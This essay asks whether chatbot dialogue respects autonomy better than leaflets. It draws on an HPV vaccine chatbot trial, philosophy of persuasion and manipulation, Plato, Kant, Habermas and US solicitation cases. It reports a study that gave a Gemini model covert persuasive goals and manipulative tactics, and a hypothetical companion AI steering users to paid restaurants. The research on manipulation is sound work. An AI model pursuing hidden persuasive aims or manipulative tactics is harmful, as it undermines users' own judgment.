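# Whether Dialogue with an AI Respects Autonomy Better than One-Way Messaging

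## The question and the terms it uses

AI persuasion through dialogue is the use of a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language, to change what a person believes or chooses. The chatbots at issue run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of it. Health systems are considering them for conversations about vaccines, and psychologists have used them to argue people out of conspiracy theories. The ethical question is whether talking with such a system respects a person's autonomy better than sending her a message she cannot answer. In a conversation she can question a claim, object to it or change the subject, which a leaflet or a broadcast does not allow. Critics reply that the chatbot fits each answer to her while she cannot inspect the aims behind its answers.

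### One parent, three messages

A parent who hasn't decided whether to vaccinate her child against human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus that can cause several cancers, might receive advice in one of three ways. She might get the same printed leaflet as every other parent, fill in a short questionnaire about her worries and receive a single letter that an AI has written for her, or exchange messages with a chatbot for a few minutes. If all three present the same facts and recommend the same choice, the facts can't explain why one would respect her more than another.

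A real trial has compared two of these messages. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to no message, their government's written HPV material, or one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Reading and chatting each took at least three minutes. Parents then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. Compared with no message, the written material raised that rating by 13.5 points, the ordinary chatbot by 12.1, and a chatbot limited to three sentences a message by 8.4. After 45 days, only the written material still had a statistically significant effect (5.9 points), but the ordinary chatbot's effect (3.7 points) fell just short of significance, and the difference between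 the two could easily be due to chance. No group reported more actual vaccinations.

Those figures measure how far each message moved parents, not how it treated them. A message's effect doesn't show whether it used good or bad means.

### Autonomy, and what respect for it asks

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "rule". Philosophers have several conceptions of it, all loosely based on the notion of self-government, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. The kind that matters for the undecided parent is her capacity and standing to form beliefs and make choices by weighing reasons for herself. The definition includes "standing" because autonomy also gives her a claim on other people to leave the decision to her, even when she reasons about it poorly.

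Medical ethics has the most detailed account of how autonomy applies to particular decisions. In the chapter *Respect for Autonomy* of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress call an action autonomous if a person performs it intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences that determine it. An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and on their view a substantial degree of each is enough. Asking whether a chatbot does better than a leaflet makes sense only because of these degrees, since neither will give the parent perfect understanding and neither is likely to control her completely.

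Respect for autonomy can mean not interfering with a person's judgment, or it can mean helping her to judge well. Beauchamp and Childress treat both as obligations. The negative obligation is not to subject autonomous actions to controlling constraints, and the positive one requires professionals to disclose information, probe for understanding, and foster adequate decision making. Non-interference alone would be too weak a standard, because a doctor could meet it while staying silent about the risks of an operation, which patients have a right to hear about. *Moving from 'fully' to 'appropriately' informed consent in genomics* makes the same point, that duties not to coerce or deceive do not by themselves explain why consent must be informed.

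The duty a person associates with respecting autonomy may depend on whether she meets the people she owes it to. For *The principle of respect for autonomy*, Ebbesen and Pedersen (2008) interviewed four Danish cancer doctors and eight molecular biologists. The biologists, who work with tissue samples and do not see the patients, described a negative duty to honour consent. The doctors described a positive duty, which they carried out in dialogue by adjusting to the patient's level and making sure that she understood. Twelve interviews are too few to generalise about two professions, but the doctors' answer bears on the leaflet, because probing for understanding requires someone who can reply.

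The vaccine case therefore looks different under each duty. The leaflet hardly interferes with the parent, but it cannot be used to find out what she has misunderstood. The chatbot can find that out, but it can also keep pressing her.

Beauchamp and Childress add that respect for autonomy has only prima facie standing, meaning that other considerations, such as public health, sometimes outweigh it. A health agency might be justified in using a less respectful message if it prevented enough cancers, but that would not settle whether the message respected autonomy.

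### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Coercion is the easiest of the three to recognise. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A clinic that threatened to stop treating the family unless the parent agreed to the vaccine would be coercing her.

Rational persuasion is changing someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence for her to assess. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) give conditions that are together sufficient for it. The speaker gets the listener to adopt an attitude, and does so only by giving her reasons for it. The listener adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons, and the speaker intends all of this. By a reason they mean a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude, such as the fact that the HPV vaccine prevents about nine in ten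 HPV-related cancers. A bribe therefore does not qualify, and neither does an invented statistic, however carefully a parent thinks it over.

Manipulation is influence that works by getting around or misusing a person's judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists everyday tactics such as convincing someone that her friends will scorn her for her choice, and drawing her attention to something she fears in order to heighten the fear. Philosophers disagree about what unites such tactics, but most accounts point to trickery, pressure or the bypassing of reason. Accounts also differ on how manipulation relates to deception. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, treats deception as a neighbouring concept that helps define manipulation's boundaries, along with rational persuasion and coercion, whereas Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating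 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, count deception as a type of manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also differ from Mitchell and Douglas over rational persuasion. The DeepMind team defines it as relying on transparent goals as well as facts and sound reasons, while Mitchell and Douglas do not list openness about one's goals among their conditions. This difference may rarely matter for a human adviser who gives honest reasons, but it matters a good deal for chatbots.

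### Three differences inside one comparison

Comparing "dialogue" with "one-way messaging" means comparing at least three things at once: whether the recipient can answer, whether the content is tailored to her, and whether she knows the speaker's aim. Familiar kinds of communication combine these in different ways.

| Message | Can she answer? | Does the content fit her in particular? | Does she know the aim? |
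|---|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | No | No | Yes, it carries the agency's name |
| Single letter from an AI | No | Yes, it draws on her questionnaire | Only if the letter states it |
| Billboard | No | No | Usually |
| Fundraising letter | No, she can only give or not give | Somewhat, if it mentions her past gifts | Yes |
| Salesman | Yes | Yes | In outline, though perhaps not his commission |
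| Teacher | Yes | Yes, down to her own mistakes | Usually |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Only if someone tells her |

A salesman and a teacher give a listener nearly the same chance to answer back, but few people would say that they show equal respect for the listener's judgment. The teacher wants the pupil to be able to work the matter out, while the salesman wants to make a sale. So people must value something in a good exchange besides the ability to answer back. A listener who knows the speaker's aim can correct for it. For example, a customer who knows that the salesman earns more on one model can discount his praise of that model.

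The table simplifies in one respect. Any dialogue involves some tailoring, because a speaker who really answers a question fits at least that reply to the person who asked it. But tailoring covers two different practices: addressing the reasons a person has given, and playing to her personality, background or weak points. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, meant the first practice when they suggested that ready-made debunking fails because it misses the specific evidence a believer relies on.

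Some experimental evidence suggests that dialogue and personalisation have separate effects. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a study in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Conversation changed attitudes 41 to 52% more than a single static message did, depending on the model, while personalising the answers to people's attitudes and demographics added little. However, replies in a conversation are still tailored to what the person has just typed, so the study separates the effect of dialogue only from that of tailoring to traits, not from that of all tailoring.

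Aims can vary while everything else stays the same. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) imagine a user who asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and is told to try a restaurant that pays to be mentioned. A celebrity endorsement would send the same words to everyone, and most viewers would recognise it as advertising. The companion's suggestion reaches one person, in reply to her own question. She can ask follow-up questions about the menu but may never think to check whether the suggestion was paid for.

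### What stands behind a chatbot's reply

Three parties shape each reply. A developer trains the model on large amounts of text, then shapes its behavior through further training, called "post-training". Whoever deploys the chatbot can write a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation begins and which the user does not usually see. The user writes messages to the chatbot. The model generates each reply from the system prompt and the conversation so far, in a way shaped by its training.

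Sehgal and colleagues published the prompts they used in the HPV trial. They used GPT-4o without training it further. Their system prompt gave the model the goal to "very effectively persuade parents" to have their children vaccinated. *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, in Science News, reports that the conspiracy researchers used much the same wording. The HPV prompt also included the reason for not vaccinating that the parent had rated highest in a survey about a week earlier, and told the model to mention it in its opening message as something that parents worry about. A parent who had marked the vaccine as unnecessary could therefore see her own answer presented as a concern other parents have.

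Before the chat, parents read a screen that said the chat's purpose was to see how humans and AI engage with complicated topics. It asked them to remember that AI is "neutral and nonjudgmental". Most parents could probably tell within a message or two that the chatbot favoured the vaccine, but the screen did not disclose that the chatbot's assigned goal was to persuade them.

A clinician checked 50 of the chatbots' more evidence-heavy replies and found every one accurate and appropriate, so the parents seem to have received genuine reasons. A parent who changed her mind because of those reasons looks like a fairly clear case of rational persuasion under Mitchell and Douglas's conditions. The main complication is intent, which Burtell and Woodside leave out of their definition of AI persuasion because it is hard to say whether an AI system has any. In the trial, the researchers intended to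 persuade, but the model picked the reasons. The same conversation does not meet Akbulut and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion because its goal was not transparent, even if the replies were accurate.

A deployer can also use the system prompt to give a model a hidden aim. Akbulut and colleagues did this in an experiment, giving a Gemini model covert goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In one version of the prompt, they told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the covert goal without those tactics and told it not to deceive participants or make things up. The comparison group flipped through information cards that also favoured one side, but participants could reply only in the chats. The HPV trial has no such control, because the government material and the chatbot differed on all three dimensions.

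### The argument

The case for dialogue with an AI can now take the form of four premises and a conclusion.

1. Respect for autonomy requires leaving the verdict to the person's own weighing of reasons.
2. Exchange does this better than one-way messages.
3. Conversation with an AI has the features that make exchange do so.
4. Nothing else about such conversation cancels the advantage.

Therefore, conversation with an AI respects a person's autonomy better than a one-way message does.

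Premise 1 states a requirement but does not claim that meeting it is enough. Mitchell and Douglas argue that giving someone reasons can still wrong her, for instance by treating her as less than a rational equal. They report that many writers assume otherwise, on the grounds that a speaker who sticks to rational persuasion leaves people to make up their own minds. Mitchell and Douglas's argument is compatible with premise 1, but it means that nobody can establish premise 4 just by pointing out that the chatbot offered only reasons.

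Premise 2 is most plausible if respect includes helping a person to judge well. In one conversation printed by Sehgal and colleagues, the parent turned out to have no objection to the vaccine. Nobody had offered it to her daughter, and she had thought the school gave it. The chatbot explained how to arrange an appointment and then answered a question about side effects. A leaflet can include a paragraph on schools, but its writer cannot find out that she needs that paragraph. If respect means only non-interference, the premise is much harder to defend, because a leaflet requires nothing of her and does not reply with another argument.

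Premise 3 depends on which features make exchange valuable. If the chance to ask questions is enough, a chatbot provides it. If the speaker must also be open to the listener's reasons, the HPV chatbot is a doubtful example. The interface sent the same system prompt at every turn, so a parent's objection could change the next reply but not the goal. The exchange was also lopsided, with parents writing about 63 words on average and the ordinary chatbot about 821.

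Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it requires that there be no cancelling factor at all. Such a factor might be a hidden aim or tailoring to a person's weaknesses. Both vary between chatbots because they depend on what the developer trained the model to do and what the deployer wrote in the prompt. The premise could hold for a chatbot that states its purpose and fail for another that runs on the same model but conceals its purpose.

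## Why reasoning in exchange has been prized

Premise 2 rests on an old idea, that exchange leaves the verdict to a person's own reasoning better than a one-way message does. Plato gave a version of it in the fourth century BC and Immanuel Kant another in the eighteenth, and philosophers, political theorists and psychologists have since added their own. Some value a speaker who can answer questions, some care about whose reasoning produces the conclusion, and some care about honesty. A conversation can have one of these qualities and lack the rest, so this section takes them one at a time.

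### A text that cannot answer

The best-known complaint about one-way messages is in Plato's *Phaedrus* (Fowler's translation, 1914), a written conversation led by Plato's teacher Socrates. Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian king who refuses to admire the new invention of writing. The king predicts that people who read many things without instruction will seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant. Socrates then compares texts to paintings, whose figures look alive but cannot answer questions. A reader who questions a text gets the same words back every time. A text also reaches everyone alike, including people with no interest in it, and only its author can defend it against unfair attacks.

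If a parent reads in a leaflet that the HPV vaccine is safe and wonders what "safe" means for a child with allergies, she can only reread the sentence. The agency could add a page of frequently asked questions, but she might have a question about one of the answers. According to an article on chatbots in The Conversation, Plato argues in the *Phaedrus* that dialogue is better than set speeches, which likewise cannot adapt to a listener.

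In conversation, a speaker can explain what the listener has not understood and defend a claim against her doubts. The defence matters more for her autonomy, because she can test the claim by putting her objection to someone who has to answer it with reasons. A reader can only accept the claim, reject it or look elsewhere.

Just before the complaint about writing, Plato includes a remark that is in tension with it. Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories, and Socrates retorts that people in the old days were content to listen to an oak or a rock, provided it spoke the truth. Like a written text, an oak can't answer questions. The two passages are consistent if truth is enough to make a message worth hearing but not enough to give the hearer knowledge. Socrates does allow that written words can remind someone of what she already knows.

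### One witness instead of many

A speaker might answer every question and still win agreement for a bad reason, such as how many other people agree. In Plato's *Gorgias* (Lamb's translation, 1925), Socrates argues with Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric who thinks it obvious that a wrongdoer can be happy, since nearly everyone would agree. Socrates replies that people refute each other this way in law courts, where the side with more reputable witnesses wins even if their testimony is false. He grants that almost all of Athens would testify for Polus. His own method needs only one witness, the person he is arguing with, and he says he will have achieved nothing until Polus confirms the conclusion.

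Socrates gets that witness by arguing only from premises that Polus accepts. Plato has Polus say that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, although doing it is "fouler", or more shameful. Socrates asks what makes anything fair, the opposite of foul, and Polus agrees that it must be either pleasure or benefit. So what is fouler must bring either more pain or more evil. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it, so it must be more evil, and Polus ends up agreeing to a view that he had said nobody in the world believed.

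Reasoning in exchange is prized here because it lets listeners use their own reasoning to decide whether to endorse a claim. A poster stating that nine in ten doctors recommend a vaccine relies on witnesses in the way Socrates disliked. His standard is too severe if it rules out all trust in others, because parents can't rerun a vaccine trial and have to rely on the people who ran it. But they can still reason about whom to trust and why, and a speaker can give them information that helps them do so.

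Socrates also puts his own beliefs at risk, or says he does. Earlier in the same work, Plato has him tell Gorgias, the famous orator, that he is as glad to be refuted as to refute, since losing a false opinion oneself is a greater benefit than ridding someone else of one. If Gorgias is not the same sort of person, Socrates adds, they can drop the conversation. This reciprocity goes further than answerability. A company's press officer may answer every question from reporters even if no question could change the company's position. The reporters can still learn from her answers, but their objections affect only what she says next, and a speaker whose conclusion is fixed can use an objection just to work out how to get round it.

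### The midwife and the catechism

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (Fowler's translation, 1921), a gifted young mathematician is troubled because he has failed to define knowledge. Socrates tells him that these are labour pains, and that he himself practises his mother's art of midwifery on minds. Socrates says he has no wisdom of his own to pass on, and that the young men who spend time with him make progress because they find "many fair things" in themselves. He helps them deliver their ideas and then tests whether the ideas are genuine.

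Kant took over this image in the *Doctrine of Virtue* (1797), the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he distinguishes three ways of teaching. In a lecture, the pupils only listen. In a catechism, the teacher asks questions that the pupils answer from memory. In a dialogue, the pupils answer by reasoning and ask questions in return. Kant calls the teacher in a dialogue the midwife of the pupil's thoughts, and he thinks the pupil's questions teach the teacher to question better.

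Kant's division shows that two people can take turns speaking while only one of them does the thinking. A catechism has as many turns as a dialogue, but the teacher has decided in advance what the pupil should say. Kant nevertheless recommended a catechism for beginners in morals, reasoning that they don't yet know what to ask. Okshevsky (2000), in *Kant’s Catechism for Moral Education*, points out that Kant wrote his sample catechism, a very short piece he called a fragment, as a dialogue between teacher and pupil. The teacher first asks the pupil what he most wants in life. The pupil says nothing, and the teacher supplies the answer. Fuhr (2000), in *The Missing Voice of the Student*, a reply to Okshevsky, describes the result as Kant's monologue on morality.

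### What speakers vouch for

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguishes two kinds of action by what speakers are trying to do: communicative action, in which people coordinate their plans by reaching an understanding that each accepts for reasons, and strategic action, in which someone tries to bring about a result by influencing what others decide. Someone who acts communicatively makes three claims whenever she speaks: that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it under shared norms, and that she sincerely means it. The hearer can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker is then obliged to respond.

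Suppose a doctor tells the undecided parent to have her daughter vaccinated. She can challenge the truth of what he says by asking whether the vaccine prevents cancer, its rightness by saying that the decision is not his business, or his sincerity by asking whether he earns a bonus for each injection. The doctor can defend the truth of his advice with trial results and its rightness with an account of his professional duties. But an insincere doctor could argue for his sincerity as fluently as an honest one, and in Habermas's view a speaker can show sincerity only by acting consistently with what he has said.

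Habermas worries about concealed strategic action, in which one party pursues his own success while letting the others believe that everyone is trying to reach an understanding. He counts the deliberate form of this as manipulation. Haggling over a used car is also strategic, but it does not raise this worry because both people know what is going on. On this view, a speaker can manipulate someone while saying only true things, by misleading her about what kind of conversation they are having. The Google DeepMind team's requirement of transparent goals comes close to this view.

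In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates also demands that his partners say what they believe. When Callicles, his most hostile opponent in the dialogue, gives an answer merely to stay consistent, Socrates tells him that he is no longer a fit partner if he speaks against his own convictions. Earlier, Socrates says that anyone testing another person's soul needs knowledge, goodwill and frankness.

Deliberative democrats are political theorists who hold that citizens owe one another a justification for the laws they impose, and they restrict which reasons count. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson ask citizens to offer reasons that others who also seek fair cooperation could accept. A voter who defends a law only by citing her scripture gives neighbours of other faiths no reason they could accept. Gutmann and Thompson call this requirement reciprocity. It is weaker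 than the openness Socrates professed, since a person can offer acceptable reasons without listening to any. Reciprocity mainly supports the idea that listeners should endorse a conclusion through their own reasoning.

The requirement is also risky without sincerity, because a speaker who looks only for reasons his listener will accept may end up saying whatever pleases her. Plato's Socrates observes that everyone enjoys words that suit his own character. He calls speech that aims only at this pleasure flattery, and contrasts it with the work of a doctor, who sometimes has to refuse what a patient wants.

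Researchers who measure the quality of discussion have found sincerity difficult to assess. The Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists built on Habermas's discourse ethics, scores what people say in a debate. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) scores online discussions using a version with seven dimensions: level of justification, content of justification, respect for groups, respect for demands, respect for counterarguments, efforts to build consensus, and engagement. None of them measures whether participants meant what they wrote, which a transcript would rarely show.

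### Whether people reason better with an opponent

Psychology offers a different defence of exchange, based on results. In 2011, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the theory holds that human reasoning evolved largely for producing and evaluating justifications in arguments with other people. Someone who thinks alone therefore tends to collect evidence for what she already believes, whereas other people would raise objections she would not have looked for. A standard example is the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people get it wrong on their own, but small groups that talk it through usually find the answer.

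If the theory is right, a parent reading a leaflet alone will have difficulty correcting her own bias. She may skim the section on benefits and dwell on the side effects, or the reverse. But the theory is about how well people reason, not whether they are respected, and a person is entitled to make a bad decision on her own. The theory also attributes the benefit of exchange to disagreement, and two people who share a prejudice can just give each other more arguments for it.

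The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that "deliberation within", a person's own weighing of considerations and imagining of other points of view, is also a basic part of democratic discussion. Li and colleagues cite his work with Simon Niemeyer on citizen juries, small groups of the public who study an issue together. The jurors' attitudes shifted more while they were gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions. This suggests that much of the weighing that autonomy requires happens in silent thought, which a leaflet can prompt, though it doesn't show that the jurors reasoned better alone.

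A written prompt may even contain the useful question. Li's team describes a 2013 study by Fernbach and colleagues in which people who had to explain step by step how a policy would work became less extreme in their views, while listing reasons for a position does not have this effect. But the evidence for written prompts is mixed. In Li and colleagues' own experiment, which also included a chatbot that asked questions, people who spent seven minutes writing answers to reflective prompts later had group discussions that were on average hardly better than those of people who had watched an unrelated video.

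### Four features

Between them, these writers give four reasons to prefer exchange:

- **Answerability:** the speaker is open to questions and objections and has to respond to them with reasons.
- **Endorsement by the listener's own reasoning:** she accepts the conclusion because she sees why she should, and not because of pressure or the number of people who already accept it.
- **Reciprocity:** each party could be changed by the other's reasons.
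- **Sincerity:** the speaker means what he says and does not pretend to seek understanding while pursuing something else.

A leaflet can have two of these features, sincerity and endorsement. A health agency can be sincere in print, and a parent can follow a written argument and accept it because she sees that it is sound, as people do with proofs in geometry textbooks. The agency might revise next year's edition after reading complaints, which is a very slow form of reciprocity, but the current leaflet can't answer the parent or give her a chance to change the agency's mind. Exchange can therefore add answerability and reciprocity. It can also help with endorsement, because a speaker who hears where she is stuck can address that point. Premise 2 is strong for an exchange with these features but weak for one in which the parties merely take turns. This leaves open whether an AI can have them.

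### Socrates as a test case

If any exchange had all four features, the conversations of Socrates should have them. He falls short on every one.

The hardest case for endorsement is in Plato's *Meno* (Lamb's translation, 1924), where Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and asks how long the sides would be if the area were doubled to eight square feet. The boy says four feet, but Socrates gets him to see that this gives sixteen square feet. The boy then tries three, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a new square in the middle. When the boy says he doesn't understand, Socrates leads him through the count. The new square contains four half-squares and the original contains two, so the new one has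 twice the area. Socrates then asks Meno, the boy's master, whether the boy gave any opinions that were not his own, and Meno answers that they were all the boy's.

That claim is hard to accept as it stands. The boy came up with the two wrong answers himself, but Socrates, who knew the solution throughout and claimed only to be asking questions, introduced the diagonal. The conversation also doesn't show whether the boy would have accepted a wrong line if Socrates had drawn it with equal confidence. And the boy was a slave answering in front of his master, so he could hardly have left.

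The claim that the idea was the boy's "own" is at least plausible if it means that he accepted the idea because he could check it, since he could count the half-squares in the sand for himself. The claim is false if it means that he thought of the idea, but endorsement doesn't require that. A pupil who follows each step of a teacher's proof holds the theorem for reasons that are now hers. Plato's Socrates also says that the boy's new opinions are "like a dream" and will become knowledge only after someone has asked him the same questions repeatedly and in different ways.

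The boy in the *Meno* is also a character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* describes the dialogue as a philosophical fiction based on real people. Plato wrote both sides, so how easily the boy is persuaded is not evidence of how real pupils respond.

Socrates' questioning in the *Theaetetus* raises a problem of answerability. Plato has him admit that people rightly reproach him for questioning others while giving no answers himself, which he excuses by saying he has no wisdom to offer. But someone who chooses every question has a good deal of influence over the conversation even if he asserts nothing, and his listener has no stated position to attack. The appeal of Socrates' image of himself as a midwife makes this easy to miss. *Socratic midwifery, Platonic inspiration*, a chapter on the passage, begins by observing that some famous texts are so familiar that readers no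 longer ask what is in them.

Socrates's irony counts against his sincerity. In the *Gorgias*, Callicles says that a happy life means having large desires and satisfying them. Socrates asks whether a man who spends his life scratching an itch is happy, and Callicles calls him a stump orator. Socrates cheerfully agrees that this is how he shamed Polus and Gorgias, and adds that Callicles is far too manly to be embarrassed. Callicles then gives the answer Socrates wants. The irony probably doesn't deceive him, since he has just complained about the tactic, and a joke that both people understand is not a lie. But the praise still puts pressure on Callicles, because he can't easily back down in front of an audience after being called fearless.

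Reciprocity is harder to judge. Socrates repeatedly says he would welcome refutation, but nobody in the *Gorgias* refutes him. That may be because he has the better arguments. He also says that his conclusions are fastened with "reasons of steel and adamant" and that everyone who has denied them has ended up looking ridiculous. He adds that he does not know how the matter stands, but an opponent could still reasonably doubt how open he is.

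### Silenced but not convinced

Callicles gives the best description of what can go wrong. In his first long speech in Plato's *Gorgias*, he explains why the two earlier speakers lost. Gorgias, he says, was ashamed to say that he would refuse to teach a pupil about justice, and Polus was ashamed to deny that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. Each conceded something he didn't believe, and Socrates used the concession to refute him. If Callicles is right, Socrates never got his one witness, because each man agreed only to avoid public embarrassment. That pressure is not so different from being outnumbered in court.

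Then it happens to Callicles, who begins by answering with conviction, later says that he has been agreeing only to oblige Gorgias, and finally suggests that Socrates answer his own questions. Socrates does so for a page or more, asking whether the pleasant and the good are the same and answering for both himself and Callicles. When Callicles rejoins the discussion, he says that Socrates seems to be right, though he cannot say how, but that he does not quite believe him. Socrates blames Callicles's love of the Athenian people and says that Callicles would be convinced if they examined the same questions more often and better.

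There is also a logical reason why refuting someone can fail to respect them. Socrates' method reveals a conflict among things a person has said, but it can't show which of them is false. Polus could have escaped by taking back his concession that doing wrong is fouler than suffering it, and Callicles thinks he should have. Someone who cannot answer an objection on the spot may still be right. Callicles complains that Socrates keeps asking petty questions until he refutes people, and a less quick-witted person might lose to such questions whatever the merits of her view.

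A defender of Socrates can reply that it is worse to leave a person's belief unexamined because she might be upset, since that treats her as someone who can't cope with reasons. Socrates holds that a false opinion about how to live is the greatest evil a person can suffer, so in his eyes refutation is a favour, though he knows it doesn't feel like one. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato has him say that people have been ready to bite him for taking some foolish notion away from them, and that they don't believe he does it out of kindness. As an argument about respect, this is incomplete, because good intentions don't give anyone the right to override a person, just as they don't give a doctor the right to operate without consent.

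The better reply is that Socrates argued with Callicles at length, using every device he had, and Callicles still withheld his assent. The verdict remained Callicles's own, as premise 1 requires. When the argument about pleasure went badly, he also withdrew his claim that all pleasures are equally good, and Socrates grumbled about being treated like a child but argued from the new position. A reader of a leaflet cannot change its argument in this way. Where Socrates did rely on shame, a defender can say that he broke his own rule that people must say what they believe, so the fault lies in how he conducted the exchange and not in exchange itself.

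This reply saves premise 2 only by limiting it to some conversations. The premise now needs a standard for telling respectful refutation from disrespectful refutation. Kant offers one in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, which also contains his division of teaching. He says we have a duty to respect a person even in the logical use of his reason. We should not call his errors absurd, but should assume that his judgment contains some truth, look for it, and explain how he came to be misled, so that he keeps his respect for his own understanding. Socrates comes close to this with the slave boy when he lets him see why a side of four feet gives too large a square. He falls short with Polus, who learns that he has contradicted himself but not how he came to believe something false.

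## When a message one can put aside leaves more freedom

Callicles kept arguing with Socrates after he wanted to stop, because he wished to oblige Gorgias. A person can stop reading a leaflet without being impolite. This difference supports the best case against premise 2, the claim that exchange does better than one-way messages.

The undecided parent can stop halfway through the HPV leaflet, reread the paragraph on side effects, compare it with what her doctor told her, and make up her mind next month. She can also throw it away without telling anyone why. In a conversation, she has to reply while she is still thinking, and if no objection comes to mind, her silence may look like agreement, perhaps even to her. She usually needs an excuse to leave. Each doubt she voices also gives a speaker who answers it another chance to persuade her.

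She may still learn more from the conversation. But weighing reasons takes time and some privacy, and with a page she can have as much of both as she likes.

### How US courts have compared talk with letters

American judges have compared conversations with letters because states restrict how lawyers may seek clients. Their First Amendment decisions concern what speech a state may ban, which is a different question from what respects autonomy. But the judges had to explain why a conversation might be more dangerous than a letter, and many of their reasons are about the listener's judgment.

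In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), an Ohio lawyer named Ohralik heard about a car accident and visited the driver, an 18-year-old in traction in hospital. He offered to represent her. She wanted to talk to her parents first, but two days later she signed a contract giving him a third of whatever she recovered. He also called uninvited on her passenger, another 18-year-old, on the day she came home from hospital, and secretly recorded most of their conversation. He told her that the driver's insurance might pay her up to $12,500 and offered to represent her for a third of the money. She said that she did not really understand what was going on, but she answered "O.K." to his offer, as he had told her to. The passenger's mother tried to cancel the next day, but Ohralik insisted that the agreement was binding.

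His tip about the insurance was useful, and the Court did not treat it as false, but it still upheld his suspension from practice. The justices pointed out that Ohio's rules left him free to tell the young women about their rights, but not to use the information as bait for a contract. They also held that Ohio did not have to prove he had harmed either of them, because the circumstances made harm likely.

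Ten years later, in *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court took the opposite view of letters. A lawyer wanted to write to people facing foreclosure suits, warning them that they might be about to lose their homes and urging them to "Call NOW, don't wait." Kentucky barred lawyers from writing for gain to people they knew needed their services. The Court ruled that a state may not ban such letters outright if they are truthful. It accepted that a homeowner might feel overwhelmed, but reasoned that she would feel just as overwhelmed reading a newspaper advertisement. The Court asked instead whether the mode of communication made it easy to exploit her condition, and noted that she could put a letter in a drawer or throw it out. Four of the justices added that a letter cannot grab its reader by the lapels, however big the type.

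In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court then declined to extend the ban on lawyers' in-person solicitation to accountants seeking business clients. Fane found clients by phoning executives and arranging to meet them, but Florida banned accountants from making any uninvited approach that asked for an immediate oral response. The Court reasoned that accountants, unlike lawyers, are trained to be independent and objective rather than to argue. Fane's prospects were experienced executives who already had accountants, chose when and where to meet him, and were under no pressure to hire him on the spot. Florida also had no studies or anecdotes showing that such calls did harm. The Court praised personal conversation because it lets a buyer judge the seller, negotiate, and ask how his service compares with others.

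Talking to a stranger to get hired was therefore dangerous at a hospital bedside but valuable in an executive's office. The effect depended on who was speaking, who was listening, and how free the listener was to wait or refuse.

### Whether the Court's reasons apply to a chatbot

If the parent finds a chatbot on the health agency's website, types a question about side effects, and can close the window whenever she likes, most of what troubled the justices in Ohralik's case is absent.

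One defence of the chatbot is that the parent started the conversation. In Ohralik's case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a person who seeks out a lawyer has picked the lawyer and the moment, has had a chance to ask family or friends, and has decided whether to come alone. The Court also quoted a consumer group's complaint that door-to-door selling takes away a buyer's decision about "when, where, and how" to enter the market. The American Bar Association (2018) likewise proposed to define solicitation as contact that a lawyer initiates and directs at a specific person who needs legal help. This defence would not cover a chatbot that messages the parent first, or one that brings up vaccines while she is rescheduling an eye test. Even if she opened the chat, asking about side effects does not obviously mean that she wants ten minutes of argument.

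She is also under less pressure to answer immediately, because she can leave a typed message for an hour or a week and then reread the whole exchange. Lawyers' regulators have disagreed about how far this helps. According to material from the Colorado Judicial Branch, people can ignore a lawyer's chat or text message without feeling "awkward or impolite", as they might on the phone. A version of the Kansas Courts' *Rule 7.3 Solicitation of Clients* instead treats "real-time electronic contact" like a visit or a call. A California ethics opinion fell somewhere in between. According to a summary by Ezel, it held that a lawyer who approached disaster victims in a chat room was not soliciting them "in person or by telephone", but presumed his message improper on another ground. All three concern a human lawyer, whom silence might offend. A program has no feelings to hurt, so politeness should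 matter less, though a chatbot that writes warmly and ends each reply with a question may still make it feel rude to stop.

The Court's worry about skilled persuaders is harder to dismiss. It contrasted a lawyer trained in persuasion with an injured or distressed person who knows little law. In the HPV trial, the system prompt made the chatbot an advocate, closer to Ohralik than to Fane. Another deployer could tell the same model to set out both sides. But Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Edenfield v. Fane* suggests that neutral instructions might not be enough. She argued that a lawyer's persuasive power comes from his expertise generally as well as his training in rhetoric. A parent who cannot check a chatbot's claims about vaccine trials is in much the same position as a client who cannot check her lawyer's claims about the law, though the parent is not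 lying injured in traction. Someone who opens the same chatbot an hour after a cancer diagnosis is closer to the people the Court wanted to protect.

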